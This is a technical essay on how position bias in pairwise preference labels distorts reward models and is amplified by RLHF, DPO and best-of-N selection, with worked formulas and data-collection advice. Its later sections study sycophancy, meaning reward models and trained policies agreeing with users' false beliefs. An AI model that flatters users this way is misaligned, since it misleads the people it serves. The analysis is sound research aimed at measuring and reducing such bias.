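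Adding a position effect for each judge also lowered the loss on held-out comparisons by 14–23% across four datasets. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, it changed the top-ranked of six models from claude-v1 to GPT-4, consistent with a separate set of human votes.

None of this involved training a reward model, so applying the formula to rewards is an inference, though the algebra supports it. If all the labels come from one annotator, multiplying that annotator's sensitivity by 0.36 gives the same predictions as multiplying every score gap by 0.36. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that with a single judge, the scores absorb any overall scale factor. Complications that a reward network has and a leaderboard doesn't, such as early stopping and features shared between prompts, could add to the shrinkage or obscure it.

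### Showing every pair in both orders

Many developers who use AI judges present each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results. This balances the order for every pair, but it does not prevent the shrinkage, because the average of the two probabilities is exactly m(d).

Suppose a judge has a position preference of b = 2.2, and one response is better than the other by 0.5. The better response has a 94% chance of winning when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. The average is 55%, compared with 62% for a judge with no position preference. If both orders are equally common, the fit still scores the better response higher, but by 0.18 instead of 0.5.

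In Liu and colleagues' data, averaging the two orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it had in a fit with a position effect. For gemma-3n-E4B, the figure was 71%. The median across the 15 judges was 93%, so the remaining loss was small for most of them.

Reward training can use the same averages. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with a language model, asked it which response was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They averaged these over both orders of the responses and trained a reward model on the averages as soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. A reward model fitted to these labels learns the shrunken gap. Human evaluators still preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels.

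If the judge's probabilities follow the additive formula, averaging the log-odds removes the shrinkage. In the example, the two log-odds are 2.7 and −1.7, and their mean is the true gap of 0.5. This works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. A judge that returns only a verdict, or is almost certain of every choice, doesn't provide usable log-odds.

Another option is to keep only the winner of the averaged comparison, as Qian and colleagues do in one version of their method. If the probabilities are accurate, the winner is the better response however strong the position effect, because m(d) exceeds ½ whenever d is positive. But pairs that differ slightly then get the same label as pairs that differ greatly.

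### When stronger optimization can make up the loss

Shrinkage that scales every reward gap equally need not harm the policy. In the formula from the first section, the trained policy is proportional to π_base · exp(β r), so only the product of the optimization strength β and the reward r matters. If position effects have multiplied every gap by 0.36, multiplying β by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, gives the same policy as the unshrunken reward. In DPO, too, the policy's shift between two responses is β times the fitted gap.

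A developer who tunes β by looking at the policy's output may make this correction without knowing that the annotators had a position preference. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses needs no correction, because it depends only on their ranking. If the preference reward is combined with another score, such as a rubric score, the developer has to rescale the preference reward separately.

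Raising β cannot recover lost information, because it multiplies the errors in the scores along with the gaps. If D = 0.8 and the order is exactly balanced, estimating a small gap to a given relative precision takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would with unbiased annotators. If the software instead picks the order of each comparison at random, it takes about 7.7 times as many, because chance imbalances in the order add noise.

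The correction also requires the shrinkage to be the same across prompts. Suppose the position preference b is 0.4 on factual prompts and 2.2 on creative ones. Small gaps keep 96% of their size on factual prompts and 36% on creative ones, so training with any single β pushes the policy about 2.7 times as hard on factual prompts as on creative ones. A developer who raises β until the creative responses improve as intended will over-optimize the factual ones.

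A separate β for each type of prompt would fix this if the reward model learned about each type separately, but it usually learns features that it applies to all prompts. Suppose accuracy and clarity each deserve a weight of 1, and the reward model learns about accuracy from factual pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy and about clarity from creative pairs that differ by one unit of clarity. With the position effects above, the fitted weights are 0.96 for accuracy and 0.39 for clarity.

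Suppose the reward model scores two new responses, one more accurate by one unit and the other clearer by two. The clearer response should score 1 higher, but it scores 0.18 lower, because its extra clarity adds only 2 × 0.39 = 0.78 while the other's extra accuracy adds 0.96. Balancing the order kept either kind of response from gaining an advantage from its position, but the reward model ranks these two wrongly, and changing β only changes how strongly this error affects the policy.

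Annotators with different position preferences can produce the same distortion. If half of them favour the first slot and half favour the second just as strongly, the average position effect is zero, but every label still comes from an annotator with a nonzero D. The gaps shrink as before, and they shrink unevenly if different annotators handle different types of prompt.

### Models that read both responses

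An order-reading model takes both responses in a single input, so it can represent b directly. If it trains on biased annotators' labels in the original display order, it minimizes loss by giving the better response log-odds of d + b when it is first and d − b when it is second. The model then reproduces the annotators' position effect in full. Balancing the order doesn't prevent this, because the input still shows which response came first.

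Developers can keep the model from learning the slot preference by adding a copy of every record with the two responses swapped and the label changed to match, so that "first" and "second" are correct equally often. This does not remove the shrinkage. If the original order was balanced, the model's best prediction for a pair becomes m(d), the same average as before.

If the original order was not balanced, adding flipped copies can hide the position preference. Suppose A always came first when the annotators chose. A then wins from the first slot with log-odds of d + b in the original records, and from the second slot with the same log-odds in the flipped copies. An order-reading model trained on both will favour A by 0.90 in either order, as would a model that scores each response alone. It will pass a swap test, in which the same two responses appear in both orders, even though 0.40 of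 its preference for A came from the slot.

Models that read both responses in order can also have position effects that don't come from annotators. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that, after initial fine-tuning, a judge for creative writing tended to score the second response higher, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first about 60% of the time. During reinforcement learning, the trained judge's overall rate of favouring the first response moved towards 50%. This suggests less position bias but doesn't establish it, because a judge that favours the first response on half of its prompts and the second on the rest would also average 50%.

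A slot preference can outweigh a model's judgment of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests RRM-7B, a reward model that reads the two responses in order, on the instruction-following benchmark PPE-IFEval. Its accuracy was 75.8% in the dataset's original order and 29.6% with every pair flipped. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing, though the first figure alone would suggest a fairly good model. When the paper uses its own judge to supply rewards, it randomizes the order so that a slot preference adds noise instead of consistently favoring one response.

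*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge with a reward for consistency. Both orders of each pair go into the same batch, and the judge earns the reward only if it identifies the better response in both. A judge that always picks the first response would be right half the time if each verdict were scored separately, but it never earns this reward.

One study constructed its training pairs so that the better response was known in advance, for example by generating the worse one from a distorted version of the prompt. This kept annotators' slot preferences out of the labels. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was correct with the responses in both orders, the study's larger judge scored 60.0%, against 48.6% for the model it started from. The measure combines consistency with accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing position effects.

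More training data may help by itself. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes two judges whose verdicts became steadily more consistent across orders during training. *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge on its own labels, reports consistency gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of their judge that scores one response at a time. They describe it as consistent by design, but it could still learn from labels that were skewed towards one kind of response because of its position.

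### The flipping experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested flipping on human labels. Its dataset has 7,118 usable pairs, and three to five people judged most of them. One of the paper's models, the Pairwise Justifier, reads both responses, writes a comparison and then names the better one. The paper measured this model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons in four categories.

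Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 88.1 for the full version, 86.1 for training on one written justification per pair instead of up to three, and 86.8 for training without flipped copies. The two lower scores come from separate removals from the full version, since Wang and colleagues write that flipping improves the score by 1.3 points, the difference between 88.1 and 86.8, and that the extra justifications raise it from 86.1 to 88.1. If the removals were cumulative, dropping the flipped copies would have raised the score by 0.7 points.

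| RewardBench category | With flipped copies | Without flipped copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 95.8 | −1.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 82.2 | 76.1 | +6.1 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 89.5 | +1.4 |
| Reasoning | 84.9 | 86.0 | −1.1 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 86.8 | +1.3 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from Chat-Hard, which tests whether the model can separate good responses from excellent ones. A position effect should do the most damage there, since b is more likely to decide the outcome when d is small. Wang and colleagues say that flipping probably helped by reducing position bias. But it also doubled the number of training examples, and two categories got slightly worse. A swap test on both versions would have given more direct evidence.

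Annotators preferred the second response slightly more often than the first, by 41.6% to 36.5%, and had no overall preference in the remaining pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may have written the second response more often, or that annotators may have been swayed by what they read last. Annotators also rated the second response as more helpful more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but these separate ratings don't settle which explanation is right because annotators gave them with both responses in front of them.

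If both explanations are partly true, flipping would not fully correct the labels. The second slot would have made the stronger models' responses look better than they were, and the flipped copies would keep that inflated preference after moving those responses to the first slot. The Bradley–Terry reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the same preferences would be exposed to the same bias. Flipping would not change them, because their loss depends only on which response was chosen and is identical for a record and its flipped copy.

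## How training on the reward enlarges a bias

Once a bias has produced a gap in the reward, training on that reward can make the favoured property far more common in the policy's responses. The increase depends on the size of the gap, the optimization strength β and how often the base policy shows the property.

### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

The RLHF penalty for leaving the base policy is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π_base(y)] over the new policy's responses. For a single prompt, training therefore tries to maximize

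Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_base(y)],

with the probabilities adding up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) is short. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives log π(y) = log π_base(y) + β r(y) + a constant, and hence the formula from the first section:

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)).

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another removes the constant:

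π(y) / π(y′) = [π_base(y) / π_base(y′)] · exp(β [r(y) − r(y′)]).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. If the rewards of all responses of kind A exceed those of kind B by a fixed gap, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(β × gap).

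The gap of 0.24 arose only because A came first in 80% of pairs. With β = 5, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A base policy that writes A half the time will write it 77% of the time after training, although A is no better than B. The table gives the results for other values of β and starting shares.

| β | Factor on the odds of A | Share of A, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
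|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 56% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 11 | 92% | 55% | 10% |
| 20 | 122 | 99% | 93% | 55% |

The annotators in this example chose A in 56% of pairs. A policy that starts at 50% and trains with β = 1 also ends at 56%. With any larger β, it writes A more often than the annotators chose it.

Much larger values of β occur in practice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which is β = 50 in the notation used here. At the ideal optimum, a gap of 0.24 would multiply the odds by about 160,000. Their training ran for 600 steps and may not have come close to that optimum, so at such values the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

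A real language model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that only mark a response as valid or invalid. If the KL penalty is also weak, the optimization tends towards policies that put nearly all their probability on a few valid responses, even though the ideal policy would keep the base model's variety. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure to concentrate, and the KL penalty only opposes it. If these few responses share a property that annotators overrated, that property could spread further than the formula predicts.

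### Comparison with an unbiased reward

One can measure the growth of a bias against the base policy, as above, or against the policy that unbiased labels would have produced. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the second comparison for annotators whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from annotators in such conditions, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response. The overall win rate of that kind of response rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the fitted gap. With β = 5, its odds after training are 1.8 times what they would have been with unaffected labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and present the effect of stress as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

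The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it half the time. If annotators judged only accuracy, the reward for agreeing would be 1 lower than the reward for correcting the user, but their bias toward agreement narrows the gap to 0.5. With β = 5, training reduces the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 7.6%. A developer who compared the trained policy only with the base policy would see an improvement, but without the bias the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

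### A preference for typical text

Some biases favour what the base policy already does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators prefer familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as quality plus α times the logarithm of the probability that the base policy gives to the response. Putting this into the closed form gives

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · quality).

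Among equally good responses, training raises every base probability to a power greater than 1. If α = 0.1 and β = 5, a joke that was twice as likely as another becomes 2.8 times as likely, and one that was ten times as likely becomes 32 times as likely. With enough optimization, the policy produces the same joke nearly every time.

To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, and related the helpfulness ratings to each response's probability under a base model. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. This is good evidence of a preference for predictable text, although equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more predictable. The estimates used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of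 the whole response, so they can't be put directly into the exponent.

### The covariance identity

Rewards normally vary within each kind of response, so a single gap doesn't describe them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) covers the general case. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

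Let g be any measurable property of a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Under the closed form, the trained policy's average of g is the base policy's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z, the base policy's average of exp(βr). Subtracting the base policy's average of g gives

change in average g = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

So training makes a property more common exactly when, among the base policy's own responses, it goes together with a high value of exp(βr).

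For a yes-or-no property this becomes easier to read. Let p be the share of the base policy's responses that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among those responses, and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

which is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. If all agreeing responses had one reward and all correcting responses another, this factor would be exp(β × gap), as before.

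When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses).

Under weak optimization, then, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.24 and a starting share of 50%, the approximation gives a rise of 6 points at β = 1, which is right. At β = 10 it gives a rise of 60 points, which is impossible because the share would exceed 100%.

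The effect over many prompts is the average of p(1 − p) × gap. A prompt on which the base policy agrees half the time gets about 25 times the weight of one on which it agrees 1% of the time. A reward that scores correction higher on most prompts can therefore increase sycophancy overall if it scores agreement higher on prompts where the base policy agrees about half the time.

Stronger optimization can also reverse the direction of change, because exp(βr) gives more weight to the highest rewards as β grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while correcting responses usually have a reward of 0 and occasionally a much higher one. Suppose 1% of the corrections have a reward of 5 and the policy starts out agreeing half the time. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.05, and its share rises to 60% at β = 0.5. The share then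 falls to 52% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 2, as the few high-reward corrections gain weight. A developer who measures only the mean gap would miss both this reversal and the opposite case, in which a few agreeing responses with extreme rewards can make a policy sycophantic even if the reward model prefers corrections on average.

### From labels to a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response directly connect the gap to the annotators' choices. For each such mixed pair, there are some log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over pairs drawn from the base policy's responses and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic, B.

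If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough labels to fit them exactly, B equals the mean reward gap. As the second section showed, the fitted score gap on every pair equals the annotators' log-odds, so the averages are equal too.

B is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose all corrections are equally good, nine in ten agreeing responses beat them 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing responses and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so B is −0.09 and the average reward is higher for correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however often annotators favour agreement.

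The proof has limited practical importance. If the ordinary agreeing responses won 95% of the time, B would be negative only if the rare ones won fewer than about one in 300 billion comparisons. The result also concerns the average reward, not the trained policy. In the 54% example, training reduces agreement only if β is below about 0.1. A policy that starts at 50% agreement rises to 57% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 5, because the exponential weighting gives almost no weight to the absurd responses. If all corrections have the same reward and agreement wins more than half of the comparisons, training with β of 1 or more always increases agreement.

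Another counterexample covers annotators whose choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. No set of scores can reproduce their win rates for two agreeing and two correcting responses. B is 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 lower for agreement. One lopsided pair, in which an agreeing response wins 98% of the time, makes B positive. Agreement wins only 48% of the mixed comparisons overall, and the fit follows that figure more closely than it follows the average log-odds.

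Shapira and colleagues show that if all the real and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With win rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 points, a B above 0.22 guarantees a reward that favours agreement. The guarantee weakens quickly when some pairs have win rates near 0% or 100%.

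The gap can also depend on which responses the annotators compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of responses in the comparisons. Two developers with identical annotators could therefore get rewards that are biased by different amounts if the annotators compared different responses.

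### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N optimizes more strongly for the reward, much as a larger β does.

Shapira and colleagues derive a matching identity. Let U be a response's reward rank, meaning the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. Then, if there are no ties for the top score,

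change in average g = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N − 1)).

This formula describes the procedure exactly, whereas the formula for training assumes an ideal optimum. Selection depends only on how the responses rank, so if agreeing responses always outscore corrections, even slightly, the selected response agrees whenever at least one of the N does. If 10% of responses agree before selection, 34% of selected responses agree with N = 4 and 81% with N = 16.

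### Reward tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark built on question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. This share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge and similar across the three reward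 models.

The reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, but they scored the wrong answer higher on about a third, which is a high rate for factual questions with known answers. Whether training on these rewards raises or lowers sycophancy overall depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how undecided the policy is on each prompt, neither of which the percentage measures.

The instructions to support the user may also have made responses sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues note that they did not control for length or emotional tone. Some of the measured tilt may therefore reflect a preference for style rather than agreement. In one of the prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the total includes these prompts, some of the agreement it counts is not an error.

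They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and applied best-of-N selection to a separate open model, which was not told to agree or disagree. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

The tilt measurement and the response selection used the same reward model, so some relationship was expected. But the measurement used instructed responses from one model, while the selection used spontaneous responses from another, so the result is good evidence that at least the direction of a tilt measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones.

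The evidence for training itself is weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared public checkpoints of the separate model before and after RLHF, and the trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This single comparison fits the theory but doesn't isolate the reward gap as the cause, and no experiment varied β to see whether the change followed the formula.

### What differs for DPO

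DPO relies on the same formula, so it enlarges a bias as much as RLHF does if the labels are unlimited and the policy can take any form. Labels that favour A by 0.24 would again raise the policy's probability of choosing A from 50% to 77% at β = 5.

The covariance identity also holds for DPO with the implied reward in place of r. It holds automatically, because the implied reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. The identity therefore predicts behaviour only when the labels determine the implied reward.

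In practice, the two methods can differ on responses that no annotator has compared. During RLHF, the policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them, so training can reinforce an unusual response that the reward model scores too highly. DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, and the probabilities of other responses change only because the same network produces them all.

The KL penalty also works differently in DPO. Most pairs have a single label, and the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. So β doesn't limit how far the policy can move on the training pairs, and the limit comes from early stopping or from other pairs that push the policy in the opposite direction. A reward model can overfit single labels in the same way, but once its scores are fixed, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy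 moves.

Shapira and colleagues did not test DPO, but other studies provide evidence that it enlarges biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies that found that policies became wordier after both RLHF and DPO. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Rafailov and colleagues in which methods without an explicit reward model also over-optimized.

### When a bias does not grow

If two responses have the same reward, the ideal policy produces them in the same ratio as the base policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that changing the penalty doesn't alter this ratio. So if balancing the order of responses has cancelled annotators' preference for one slot, that preference doesn't shift the policy between equally good kinds of response, however strong the optimization.

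Growth is also small when the base policy almost never varies in the property, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a base policy that assigns high probability to factually correct responses whatever the user believes. If it agrees with a false belief in 1% of responses, a gap of 0.24 at β = 5 raises the rate only to 3.2%.

This protection has a limit, since training multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever their starting value. The property reaches half of all responses when β × gap equals the log-odds against it in the base policy, which are 4.6 for a starting share of 1% and 9.2 for one of 0.01%. In practice, a very rare property may spread less than this suggests, because it earns no reward if the policy never produces a response with that property during training.

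Ordinary training can also leave a property unchanged. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, RLHF with an unmodified public reward model did not change the policy's average expressed confidence or its average accuracy on factual questions. The reward may not have favoured confidence on the policy's own responses, or 600 steps may have been too few for a small gap to show.

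## Collecting comparisons so that position cannot favour one kind of response

To stop a position preference from favouring one kind of response, developers need to randomize the order of every pair, show both orders equally often within each kind of comparison, and record the order the annotator saw.

### Assigning the order

Randomly assigning responses to slots makes position independent of every other property of a response, including those nobody recorded. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response, and one explanation Wang and colleagues gave was that stronger models had filled that slot more often. Random assignment would have ruled this out. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) randomized the order. Humans chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time, so the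 excess reflects the judge's position bias.

Randomization only balances the order on average. Among 25 pairs of one kind, a 15-to-10 split is unremarkable. If the two kinds of response are equally good, that split produces a fitted gap of 0.08 when b = 0.4 and 0.32 when b = 2.2. It is safer to fix the numbers in advance:

1. Group the pairs by the two models that wrote the responses and by the type of prompt.
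2. For each group, make a list with equal numbers of "A first" and "B first", shuffle it, and assign one entry to each pair. If one model wrote both responses, decide at random which to call A.
3. Divide the work so that each annotator sees each group in both orders.
4. If several annotators judge the same pair, use an even number of them and show each order to half.

The third step matters because annotators differ. Liu and colleagues show that balancing the order protects against position bias only if it is balanced within each judge and each comparison, which equal totals don't guarantee. Suppose A and B are equally good. One annotator, with b = 2.2, always sees A first, and another, with b = 0.4, always sees B first. Each response is first in half of the comparisons, but A wins 65% of them, which produces a fitted gap of 0.62.

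Balancing positions for each model is also weaker than balancing them for each pair of models. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and had each model supply the first and second response equally often. Under that rule, model A could still always appear before B, B before C, and C before A. If those three pairings used different types of prompt, a reward model could learn a preference for A's style on one type and for C's on another.

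### Storing the slot with the label

Each record should contain the prompt, the two responses in the order displayed, and the annotator's choice. It should also identify the annotator, the source models and the prompt type, and link repeated judgments of the same pair. A developer can produce "chosen" and "rejected" records from this format at any time, but can't reverse the conversion.

Suppose an annotator makes 2,000 comparisons with d = 0.5 and b = 0.4. A wins 711 of the 1,000 in which it comes first and 525 of the 1,000 in which it comes second, and the difference shows the position effect. Conversion leaves only 1,236 records with A chosen and 764 with B chosen. An annotator with no position preference and a true gap of 0.48 would produce the same records, so no later analysis can distinguish the two annotators.

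Treating the chosen response as if it had been first makes matters worse, because the "first" response then wins every comparison. A model with an order term can then lower its loss indefinitely by raising b, without learning anything about the responses. Liu and colleagues keep their records in display order because relabelling the winner as first would erase the information the order term measures.

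A stored slot can't separate quality from position if one kind of response always came first. One remedy, as described earlier, is to show some pairs in the other order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that a judge's position effect can also be identified when every pair appears in only one order, provided that the comparisons form a suitable loop. Suppose A is first against B, B against C, and C against A. The log-odds that the first response wins are

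(r_A − r_B + b) + (r_B − r_C + b) + (r_C − r_A + b) = 3b

when added around the loop. The scores cancel, leaving only the position effect. In general, going round the loop, one adds b when the response named first was also displayed first and subtracts it otherwise. The design works if all the scores are connected by comparisons and at least one loop has a nonzero total.

Reward-modelling data contain few such loops because most responses appear in only one comparison. The fit therefore has to separate quality from position through features that many responses share. Random order helps here too, because it prevents any text feature from being consistently associated with one position.

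Cai and colleagues also tested a nearly one-sided design on three benchmarks, using five order-sensitive AI judges and swapping only 5% of the pairs. A pooled fit that ignored order and judge identity became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with an order term remained stable. A small share of swapped pairs can therefore be enough to estimate the position effect when each judge supplies many comparisons.

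### Three uses of both orders

If annotators judge each pair in both orders, developers can average the two results, fit an order term, or keep only pairs where the two judgments agree. These options give different rewards.

With d = 0.5 and b = 0.4, averaging gives A a win rate of 61.8%, which corresponds to the attenuated gap of 0.48 described earlier.

Developers can also treat the two judgments as separate data points and fit an order term, b, along with the reward during training. They then use only the reward. If the additive formula holds, this recovers the full gap of 0.5. If annotators have different position effects, they need separate values of b, because a single shared value would leave the estimated gap somewhat too small.

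The consistency filter keeps a pair only if the annotator chooses the same response in both orders. If the two judgments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

- A wins twice with probability 0.711 × 0.525 = 37.3%.
- B wins twice with probability 0.289 × 0.475 = 13.7%.
- The choices conflict in the remaining 49.0%, and the filter discards the pair.

Among the surviving pairs, the odds in A's favour are 37.3 to 13.7, or 2.72 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.0. The filter has removed b and doubled the gap. This holds for any values of d and b, because multiplying the two odds means adding their logarithms:

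(d + b) + (d − b) = 2d.

The table shows what each method would learn from the same annotators, and from annotators with a much stronger position effect.

| Use of the two judgments (true gap 0.5) | Pairs kept, b = 0.4 | Fitted gap, b = 0.4 | Pairs kept, b = 2.2 | Fitted gap, b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average them | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Fit an order term | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
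| Keep only consistent choices | 51% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |

Halving the optimization strength β corrects a uniform doubling. Without that correction, the filter pushes the policy twice as hard towards whatever the annotators prefer, including text-linked biases, which are part of d. If annotators add 0.3 to the log-odds of the longer response, the filtered labels add 0.6.

The exact doubling requires the two choices to be independent, which is doubtful when the same person or AI judge makes both. At the other extreme, the annotator forms a single impression of the pair, including any random error, and the slot then shifts that impression by b in one direction or the other. A would win both times in 52.5% of pairs and B in 28.9%, so the filter would discard only 18.6%, and the surviving log-odds would be 0.60 instead of 1.0. The filter would multiply small gaps by about 1.2 when b = 0.4 and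 by 1.8 when b = 2.2. Annotators with stronger slot preferences would therefore have more exaggerated gaps, and no single change to β could correct all of them.

Some developers keep the conflicting pairs and label them as ties, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. If a tie counts in the fit as half a win for each response, A's total is 37.3% plus half of 49.0%, or 61.8%. Averaging gives the same result, with the same attenuation.

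### What the filter does to difficult prompts

The filter discards more pairs when the two responses are close in quality. The table assumes that the two judgments are independent.

| True gap | Discarded, b = 0.4 | Discarded, b = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 80% |
| 2 | 22% | 55% |
| 4 | 4% | 14% |

Prompts where annotators struggle to tell good answers from bad ones therefore lose most of their pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 easy pairs with a gap of 2 and 1,000 difficult pairs with a gap of 0.5. With b = 2.2, about 452 easy pairs and 198 difficult ones remain, so the difficult pairs fall from half of the data to 30%. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns mostly from features that decide easy comparisons, and its scores on difficult prompts are noisier. If subtle reasoning errors matter mainly on difficult prompts, the reward model is trained on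 fewer examples of them.

Consistency also does not show that a choice was correct. When two responses are equally good and b = 0.4, 48% of pairs pass the filter by chance, and their labels are random. Developers who use the filter should report how many pairs it removed from each prompt type. They should also keep the discarded judgments, which contain most of the evidence about the annotators' position effect.

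### Forced choices and ties

When annotators must choose between two equally good responses, position can determine which one they choose. With a position bias of b = 0.4, they choose the first response 60% of the time. A tie option gives them an alternative, but how much it helps depends on how position affects them.

A tie option removes the effect completely if annotators choose by slot only when they notice no difference. But the slot may instead change how good each response seems. Suppose annotators report a tie whenever the perceived difference, including the effect of the slot, is below 1 in log-odds. With equally good responses and b = 0.4, they choose the first response 35% of the time, the second 20%, and a tie 45%. Counting ties as half a win gives the first response 58%, slightly less than under a forced choice. Dropping the ties gives it 64%, slightly more than under a forced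 choice.

Wang and colleagues left a tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences. Annotators chose one of three strengths of preference for either response, scored from −3 to 3 with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid. Small differences may carry real information, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating. However, the responses' positions could have produced some of this agreement.

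Most of the imbalance between slots came from weak preferences. Annotators called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points separating the slots overall. This is consistent with annotators favouring the second slot when the responses were close in quality, although stronger models in that slot could also have contributed.

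Wang and colleagues then removed many of the doubtful pairs. For each pair, they took the three most similar scores and dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points, which excluded 10% of tasks. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three scores, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of samples that rounded to zero. Scores of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33 and round to zero. A chance-corrected measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

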